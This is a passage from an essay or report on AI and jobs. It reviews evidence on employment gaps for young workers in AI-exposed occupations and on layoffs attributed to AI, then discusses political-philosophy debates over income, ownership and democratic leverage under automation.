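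The 19 per cent gap is the paper's main estimate. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The rest comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, since young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The figure therefore does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. The 2025 version's headline figure of 13 per cent came from a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's overall fortunes. By the simpler measure behind the 19 per cent figure, the gap was 15 per cent at the time, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six.

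Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent. For workers of all ages, employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent across all occupations and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

They also tested whether Anthropic's labels predict employment growth. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about ten percentage points less for each standard deviation that an occupation's AI use leaned further towards automation. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where AI use leaned towards augmentation. The labels therefore seem to be informative about whole occupations, though they can't be used to predict whether a particular worker's job is safe.

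One possible explanation is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from practice. A new tax clerk knows mostly the rules, while one with ten years' experience also knows which arguments work with the tax authority and which customers forget to mention a second job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on written knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on practice.

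Some other studies also find that people starting their careers are doing worse. Anthropic's study found that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into the most exposed jobs had slowed by about 14 per cent by early 2026, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

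### Studies that find no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the whole labour market instead. Writing for Brookings, its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, a smaller share of people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. None of its measures of exposure, automation or augmentation was visibly related to employment or unemployment.

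The 2026 updates did not change that conclusion. Early in the year, the Budget Lab found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before, according to Briefly. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's 14 October analysis also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment jumped in the summer of 2026 among recent graduates, where an effect seemed most likely. They found no jump relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant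 increase in 2026.

### How both sets of results could be right

Age explains part of the disagreement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those young, exposed workers equals roughly 1 per cent of all employment. A study of the entire labour market could easily miss a change that small, especially if older workers in the same occupations were doing well. The mix of occupations would also look much the same if a tax office hired experienced clerks instead of 23-year-olds.

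The studies also measure different outcomes. A graduate who cannot get an accounting job and works in a restaurant instead is not counted as unemployed, but her situation would show up in the Census Bureau's earnings figures and in the ADP data on exposed jobs. Anthropic's early-2026 study found slower hiring of young people and no clear rise in unemployment, as one would expect if many of them were settling for other work.

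Interest rates are a common rival explanation, because they rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, when the gap was opening. Expensive borrowing could have hurt hiring in industries that employ many people in exposed jobs. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and adjust for sensitivity to interest rates, a gap of about 18 percentage points remains. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect employment generally but do not explain why beginners in exposed jobs did so much worse.

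Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, and adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed jobs may be affected only because they employ a lot of graduates. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data do not show which of these is happening.

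The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Young workers in exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2023, when few employers made much use of AI. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which AI was common enough at work for an effect on graduates to show up. If they are right, something else probably caused at least the early part of the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged during the pandemic, though they had returned to roughly their earlier relationship by November 2022.

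Results also vary with the firms in the sample and the measure of exposure. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's data on actual use and found no effect on employment up to 2025. It did find that real wage growth had slowed in the most exposed occupations, mainly among low earners. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young workers in exposed occupations but little change in base pay.

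The evidence that beginners in exposed jobs have fallen behind is fairly good, and AI is a plausible cause of some of it. But nobody has shown how much, and both the education result and the early start count against attributing the whole 19 per cent to AI.

### Layoffs in AI's name

AI's effect on jobs looks larger in companies' announcements than in the payroll data. TechTarget (2026) cites Layoffs.fyi, a tracking site that had counted more than 127,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026 and attributed over 97,000 of them to AI. But the site counts a layoff as AI-related if the company replaced people with AI, wanted to save money to invest in AI, or was responding to changes that AI had caused in its market. According to The Biggish, employers across the American economy cited AI for more than 50,000 job cuts in 2025, about 4.5 per cent of the total.

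Many employers are cutting jobs before AI can do the work. In a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world, 60 per cent said they had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI (Intelligibberish, 2026). Harvard Business Review published the results in January 2026 as *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026).

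Intelligibberish describes another figure from the survey, 2 per cent, in two different ways. One article gives it as the proportion of those cuts that were based on what AI had actually achieved. A later article, *Companies Are Blaming AI for Layoffs. The Numbers Tell a Different Story* (2026), gives it as a proportion of executives, which would be about 20 people. Both readings suggest that such cuts were rare, but neither provides a count of jobs. An executive who had removed one post could have given the same answer as one who had removed 500.

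Suppose a tax office dismisses a clerk and says AI is the reason. Its form-filling tool may already do her work. The owner may instead expect a better tool next year and have her colleagues cover for her until it arrives. The office may need her salary to pay for software, as Meta reportedly hoped its layoffs would help pay for data centres. Or it may have lost customers, and the owner cites AI to seem modern rather than admit that business is bad. The clerk loses her job in every case, but her dismissal shows what AI can do only in the first. In the second, the owner may have to hire someone again if the new tool disappoints.

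Critics call the last of these "AI washing". In a survey of 1,000 managers by Resume.org, which The Biggish also reports, 59 per cent admitted to presenting layoffs as the result of AI because this sounds better to investors than financial trouble. Only 9 per cent said AI had fully replaced any workers. These findings are consistent with the survey in Harvard Business Review, though a survey by a CV-writing website is not strong evidence.

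Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because an employer that stops hiring has nothing to announce. If two of the ten clerks leave voluntarily each year and the owner replaces neither, the office has six clerks after two years without any layoffs. The ADP data show this pattern. A count of layoffs would miss it, but would include thousands of people whose work no machine has taken over.

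### Developers' aims and employers' choices

These figures are more useful for testing developers' forecasts than their aims. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs. Beginners are the group that has fallen behind, but their relative shortfall of 19 per cent is far below half, and his deadline is still years away. Overall employment has been stable, which fits Altman's admission that he had expected more losses by now. That stability gives little support to anyone's prediction for 2030, because the models will be different and employers will have had longer to use them.

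Developers' aims are harder to test because employers decide how to use AI in their workplaces. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sold these companies the software, but their managers decided whom to hire, so the drop in hiring doesn't show that Anthropic wanted it.

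The large share of automation in business use does not show whether businesses are replacing workers. Amodei wants to steer customers towards doing more with the same people. A tax office that automates its forms so that its clerks can search for missed refunds would send Claude the same requests as one that automates them to dismiss the clerks. Anthropic would have to know what happened to the staff afterwards to tell whether its steering had worked.

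Developers have some influence over how people use AI through the products they design. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares people who wrote blog posts and articles in its chat products with people who wrote them in Claude Code. The typical chat user went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code user gave a single instruction. Across all kinds of work, Claude acted more independently in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same task. Some of them probably chose Claude Code because they already wanted to delegate, but a company that builds a tool for handing over whole tasks is still partly responsible for the result.

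Anthropic's treatment of its own staff is more revealing because the developer is also the employer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour of employees' work. Staff produced more code and closed more sales per person, but they could not keep up with what the agents wrote. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read it all. Managers therefore began to look for judgement and independence in new recruits more than technical expertise, which beginners might at least have learned at university.

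This looks like a small version of what Amodei has warned about, inside his own company, although a smaller share of junior hires does not necessarily mean fewer of them. If a growing company goes from hiring 30 juniors among 100 technical staff to 60 among 300, the junior share drops from 30 to 20 per cent while the number of juniors hired doubles. Most employers are growing much more slowly than that, and would probably hire fewer beginners if they copied Anthropic's mix of recruits.

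## Whose interests should advanced AI serve?

Payroll records can show whether employers are replacing clerks with AI, but they can't settle whether employers should. The developers, economists, unions and churchmen who have tried to answer that question disagree about what AI is for, who should direct it, how people should get their income and who should hold power afterwards. The table compares their positions. The last column, on power, is partly inference because few of them discuss the subject in detail.

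| | What is AI for? | Who directs it? | How do people get their income? | Who holds power afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's founders | Doing all paid work | Nobody in particular, since competition fixes the outcome | Investments, rent and government transfers | Voters, and whoever owns the machines |
| Musk | Making work optional | Not stated | Federal cheques | The government that sends the cheques, and the owners of AI |
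| Anthropic | Curing disease and speeding up science, with job losses as an unwanted effect | AI companies, under laws that democracies make | Wages for as long as possible, then perhaps transfers | Elected governments, if they act early |
| OpenAI | Helping users do more valuable things | Users, on OpenAI's terms | Wages, and dividends from a public wealth fund | Many users, though OpenAI runs the service |
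| Microsoft | Serving people in particular fields | The business that deploys it, within Microsoft's code | Mostly wages | Many firms instead of a few AI companies |
| Meta | Invention, and a personal assistant for everyone | Each user, on Meta's system | New jobs and small businesses | Individuals who check one another, though Meta runs the system |
| Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson | Making human expertise more valuable | Developers and employers, with a push from government | Wages | Workers whom employers still need |
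| AFL-CIO and TUC | Making jobs better and safer | Employers, after bargaining with staff | Wages and a share of the gains | Employers and unions together |
| Sanders | Shorter hours and shared wealth | Companies with workers on the board | Wages, company shares and a public fund | Workers and the public, as part-owners |
| Catholic Church | Assisting human judgement | People who stay responsible for decisions | A just wage, or support that leaves room for real responsibility | Governments and employers with duties to every person |

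Nobody in the table wants AI to serve only its owners, and all hope most people will have a decent income. They disagree about whether it matters where the income comes from. Musk and Mechanize's founders think a large enough payment is at least as good as a wage. The economists and unions want people to keep earning, partly because employers have to listen to workers they need, and the Church values work for what it does for the person doing it. Political philosophers were arguing long before AI about whether a fair society should compensate people for market outcomes that hurt them or change who owns what in the first place.

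### Free exchange and the ownership of capital

Liberals believe each person should be free to live and trade as she likes under the same rules as everyone else. In the simplest version of this view, the owner of the tax office may buy software for the same reason that a customer may stop buying tax returns. The clerk has a right to her savings and to look for other work, but no right to the owner's money.

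The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known example of this view in 1974. In his example, a million basketball fans each freely pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000. Nozick saw no injustice in that, provided the fans had got their money fairly. By the same reasoning, if 100 million people each pay an AI company $20 a month, the company is entitled to its $24 billion a year. The argument works well for the customers, who chose to pay, but less well for the clerk, who agreed to nothing and whose old letters to the tax authority may have helped to train the system.

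The philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would accept if they did not know whether they would be owners or clerks. He concluded that inequalities should benefit the worst-off, and that citizens should have a fair chance to influence politics whatever their wealth. Many readers took this as a defence of the welfare state, in which the government leaves markets free and then taxes the winners to compensate the losers. Rawls rejected that reading in his later work. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, ranks this change among the most important in Rawls's thought.

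*Property owning democracy* (2010) lists, from Rawls's own text, the five kinds of regime he compared: laissez-faire capitalism, welfare-state capitalism, state socialism with a command economy, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. He thought only the last two could be just. He objected that welfare-state capitalism leaves capital in the hands of a few people, who can then dominate politics. A property-owning democracy would prevent this through "the widespread ownership of assets and human capital" (quoted in HuffPost) at the start of each period, leaving less to redistribute at the end.

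Suppose machines in a small country earn $12 million a year and its 100 ordinary families earn nothing. In a welfare state, one rich family owns all the machines, and the government takes half of what they earn and pays each ordinary family $60,000. In a property-owning democracy, the rich family owns half the machines and the ordinary families own the other half, so each ordinary family gets $60,000 in dividends. Everyone's income is the same in both cases. But in the welfare state, the rich family could gain up to $6 million a year by persuading parliament to cut one tax rate. In the property-owning democracy, it would have to persuade parliament to confiscate property from 100 families, who also hold half the shareholder votes.

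Half of Rawls's remedy might not work under full automation, however. By "human capital" he meant education and trained skills, which for most people are worth far more than their savings. If machines made those skills worthless, a household would need $1.2 million in other assets, earning a 5 per cent return, to have an income of $60,000 a year. America's roughly 130 million households would together need $156 trillion. That is most of the wealth they own now, and the richest tenth own the greater part of that wealth.

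Rawls's distinction separates proposals that look alike. Musk's federal cheques would be welfare-state capitalism on a large scale. Altman's 2021 plan was much closer to a property-owning democracy, because citizens would have received shares they could keep. The public wealth fund that OpenAI now favours falls between the two, or would be a form of liberal socialism if it grew large enough. The state would own the shares on citizens' behalf, so citizens would get the returns but could not sell the shares or vote with them.

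Ownership would not stay widely spread without repeated government intervention, because some families would sell their shares and others would invest badly, as National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* points out. The article also argues that Rawls knew too little about how the American economy works. Narveson (2017), in *'Property-Owning Democracy'? 'Liberal Socialism'?*, finds Rawls's requirements much less clear than most people think and argues that the only clarified version favours a capitalist welfare state. That conclusion may be right for an economy where most people have skills to sell, but Rawls's worry about politics is much harder to dismiss if a few people own everything productive and the rest have only their votes.

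### Security outside the market, and control inside the workplace

Social democrats also want to spread wealth, but they hold that some things should not depend on what a person owns or can sell. The IMF's *Understanding the Social State* (2022) credits public provision with giving everyone the education, health care and support in old age that only an elite could once afford. It argues that economists usually misdescribe people as individuals who borrow for school, insure themselves and save for retirement, when humans have looked after the young, the sick and the old collectively since they were hunter-gatherers.

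A public service protects people in ways that a payment does not. If a woman living on a payment of $60,000 a year needs a $200,000 operation, the payment will not cover it, while a public health service treats her whatever the price. Cash also lets landlords raise rents, which is less of a danger if the state builds homes. Liberals reply that services make choices for people, some of whom would rather have the money. A state could provide both, and it could more easily afford the services if AI made medicine as cheap as Amodei hopes.

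The other part of the social-democratic answer is shared control at work, through works councils, union contracts and seats on the board. Well-paid workers need this too, because a clerk on a good salary may still have software recording her every keystroke. But full automation would undermine shared control much more than it would undermine public services. A company with no staff would have no works council and no employees to fill the board seats reserved for them. Social democrats would have to give those seats to somebody else, such as customers or the public. Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies would be a step in that direction.

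### The case for an end to necessary work

A clerk who works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years spends 90,000 hours at work. Some people think society should be glad to give her those hours back. Barnett and colleagues suggest that future legal systems may regard human labour as "superfluous or even inhumane", as the law now regards child labour, and that people will study, play, travel and see their friends instead.

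Korinek (2022) defends a similar conclusion more carefully, by separating the income people get from work from its other benefits, such as structure, purpose and meaning. People who enjoy those benefits could keep working to get them. Governments would have reason to encourage work only if it also helped other people, for example by keeping society connected or politics stable, or if workers underestimated what it did for them. Korinek conjectures that even then, society would do better in the long run to find other ways of providing the same benefits.

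Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, a third for the work itself, 23 per cent for the company of others and 17 per cent for the status. These proportions hardly varied with income or between office and manual workers, so professionals are not the only people who find meaning in work.

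Most people would nevertheless leave their job if someone guaranteed them the same income. Typical workers would leave for 70 per cent of their pay if they worked mainly for money, and for 80 per cent if they valued the work itself. For a clerk on $60,000, that means $42,000 or $48,000. But a fifth of workers would stay even if they were offered 120 per cent of their pay to leave, so two of the ten clerks in the tax office would probably turn down $72,000 a year to stop working.

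These answers only partly support the post-work view, because each person was imagining leaving a job while everyone else still had one. Among workers motivated by status, 55 per cent said they would start a business or look for another job, which they could not easily do if machines did all the paid work. Among those who valued the work itself, 57 per cent said they would volunteer or care for someone. They could still do that, though it might mean less to them if a machine could do it better.

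### Two countries with the same income

In two hypothetical countries, the median household has $60,000 a year to spend, and prices and public services are the same. In the first, the wage country, people earn the money by working. In the second, the transfer country, machines do nearly all the work, and the state taxes the companies that own them and pays every household.

People in the transfer country have more freedom in one way, because their time is their own and they have no boss. A woman in the wage country has to work for somebody, but she can choose among thousands of employers, and if she wants $70,000 she can take extra hours or train for a better job. In the transfer country she has one payer, whom she cannot leave without emigrating, and no reliable way to raise her income. Her freedom there also depends on the terms of the payment. She can do almost anything she likes with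 her day if the money comes unconditionally, but if officials can stop it because she missed an appointment or joined a protest, they have power over her much as a boss would.

Rawls thought self-respect might be the most important thing a just society helps its citizens to have. Work gives many people self-respect, but a humiliating job can take it away. The transfer country might do quite well if its citizens saw the payment as their share of a common inheritance, and badly if they saw it as charity. Amodei considers purpose in such a world "a matter of attitude", but such attitudes are hard to adopt alone. A former clerk may be sure her worth does not depend on a salary and still dread a neighbour asking what she does.

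Households are more secure in the wage country than in the transfer country, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose that each year one household in 20 in the wage country loses half its income because someone falls ill or loses a job. In the transfer country, there is a one-in-20 chance each year that parliament halves everyone's payment. The average loss in both countries is $1,500 per household per year. But households in the wage country can insure each other, since the 19 that are still earning could cover the twentieth's whole loss for about $1,580 each. When parliament cuts the payment in the transfer country, everyone loses income at once, and only the owners of the machines have money to help.

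A country could reduce that risk by having more than one payer. *Automation and Political Power* suggests splitting the payments among unrelated funds and trusts, or even among governments that would each pay everyone on Earth, so that no single bad actor could cut a person off. It would also help if people owned shares in their own names. Both arrangements still need courts that will enforce them against powerful people, so the transfer country can match the wage country's security only if its citizens keep their political influence.

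### Oil, taxes and the need for people

Citizens of both countries can vote, but according to the leverage argument, only those in the wage country can count on their votes continuing to matter. Rulers look after people they need, and they now need most people to produce goods, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. Full automation would end that need, and with it the rulers' main reason to share wealth or hold honest elections.

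Amodei accepts this argument. He believes democracy is ultimately protected by the fact that the economy cannot run without most of the population. He fears that a very small group could become so rich that it controlled government policy while everyone else lost influence, and he thinks this may already be starting. He points out that data centre construction now accounts for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies.

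*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument, comparing AI to oil. States that depend on revenue from oil or minerals have little financial reason to educate their people or keep them healthy, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on revenue from AI to behave the same way. They would see the curse taking hold if taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 per cent). In 2022, taxes on companies of all kinds supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country.

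Oil states differ widely, however. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

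Drago and Laine cite political scientists who attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. That fear gave citizens leverage that did not come from their work. Norway had no revolt, and it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that strong democracies did not. They use Norway to show how rare good government is, but the same evidence is rather encouraging for people who already live in an established democracy.

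AI is more worrying than oil because it could make a state less dependent on its people. Norwegians still staff their own hospitals and army, and their work pays most of the country's taxes. A fully automated state could do without soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a position no country has ever been in. Unlike oil, its AI would not run out, so the state would have no reason to prepare for a day when it needed people again.

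*Position* calls for governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. But a government that lived on such a tax would have the same problem as one that lives on oil, because it would not depend on its citizens for revenue. Giving citizens shares in the AI companies and taxing their dividends would be safer, because it would restore that dependence. Even that arrangement might not last. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, asks what would stop a government from seizing a valuable resource from owners who have no other leverage.

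In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They think people could lose control without a coup or any plot by AI systems, as companies and governments hand over one function after another to machines that do it better. People could lose their roles in culture and companionship as well as their jobs, and each loss would make the next harder to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness, because people who still have votes and jobs in the early stages could interrupt that progress. It is harder to say whether they would notice the problem in time, since no single step would seem like the obvious time to object.

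### Podcasters and pensioners

Keeping everyone in work would not necessarily preserve their leverage. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti imagines an economy in which machines produce the necessities and people have pleasant jobs as podcasters, fitness instructors and craft brewers. Borretti suggests that, roughly, a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that matters. Medieval peasants grew all the food but could not organise, while the podcasters could organise in an afternoon but nothing would happen if they all went on strike. By this reasoning, even Zuckerberg's "abundance of jobs" could leave people powerless.

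Pensioners are the obvious counterexample, since they can neither fight nor strike. Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that retired voters have enough influence to make governments protect pensions and keep inflation low at the expense of growth and jobs. A reply in *The Political Quarterly* objects that older people don't all want the same policies and may not vote consistently enough to get them. Even so, British governments protected pensions through two decades of disappointing growth, although employers don't need pensioners' labour.

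In the transfer country, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, so no party could win an election without them, which strengthens the objection. But pensioners also have allies. A worker of 45 who votes to cut pensions is cutting her own, and many workers have parents who would otherwise need their money. The owner of a thousand data centres does not expect to live on the transfer one day. Pensioners have also succeeded through voting because the soldiers, police and election officials who enforce the result are themselves citizens with parents.

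Some writers doubt that votes ever controlled economic power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that modern democracies have always combined free elections with great inequality, and that expecting them to restrain the power of AI is "simply delusional". This goes too far, because voters in rich countries have won progressive taxes and very large welfare states. But those voters were also workers, and we cannot tell from history whether their votes or their work did more to win them.

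Leicht takes a middle position between a cynical view and a hopeful one. On the cynical view, people have welfare and democracy because they have the power to strike or revolt. On the hopeful view, people share more as they get richer, and will go on doing so. Leicht concedes that redistribution kept growing even after armies became small and technical, when ordinary people were less of a military threat. He expects habit to keep institutions working for some time after full automation, but then expects them to decay as the owners of AI stop identifying with people who live on transfers. He argues that a low cost would not protect these transfers, and points out that the United States cut its foreign aid although it was cheap and did a great deal of good.

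This is the most convincing version of the argument, though it is a judgement about how people behave that no one can yet test. It does not imply that democracy will fail. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and thinks AI could also bring unprecedented freedom. But people would notice slow decay only when they had lost the means to reverse it, so it is sensible to settle ownership and legal rights while employers still need workers. Altman wanted the constitution to set a range for his tax so that voters could not keep raising it, but the lower limit might matter more in a country whose voters had no leverage.

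### Who gave the developers the choice?

An AI company is entitled to decide what it will build and which customers it will refuse, and its staff may know better than anyone what the technology can do. But a purpose such as full automation would change how everybody gets their income, including people who have never used the product. Customers cannot consent to this on behalf of others, such as a clerk whose employer buys the software.

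Mechanize's founders argue that nobody can prevent full automation, and if that is true, nobody needs permission for it. But they also write that their goal is "to realize this future as soon as possible". If they can bring it forward, then at least its timing is a choice, and they are making it for others. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who warned that once a technology is entrenched, people talk of it as inevitable and those who object look like "dreamers and fools". Leicht thinks most people would turn down full automation if they saw the terms and the odds, and he writes that "they should get a say" even though they might be wrong.

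Some developers partly agree. Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and is probably inadequate for governing AI companies. He wants others to watch the companies closely and says, unusually for a chief executive, that the people leading the boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. But if giving up power is voluntary, they can also choose to keep it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits so that anything above the cap would go to humanity. By April 2025, as Drago and Laine point out, it was already changing its structure to remove the cap.

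Legislatures usually make the decisions that bind everyone, but AI companies lobby them and fund election campaigns. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with separate juries for safety, the economic transition, rights and global questions. Jurors would not need campaign money, and they could hear from experts without hiring them. An assembly could tell developers what the public wants, but developers would not have to comply unless a parliament turned its conclusions into law.

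Elections and assemblies also leave out people in other countries. Most of the customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied lived in the Philippines and served an American software company's customers. They have no vote in the United States, whose laws govern the leading AI companies. If Congress taxed those companies and paid the proceeds to American citizens, it could answer most of Americans' objections to losing their jobs, but agents in the Philippines who lost their jobs to AI would receive none of the money.
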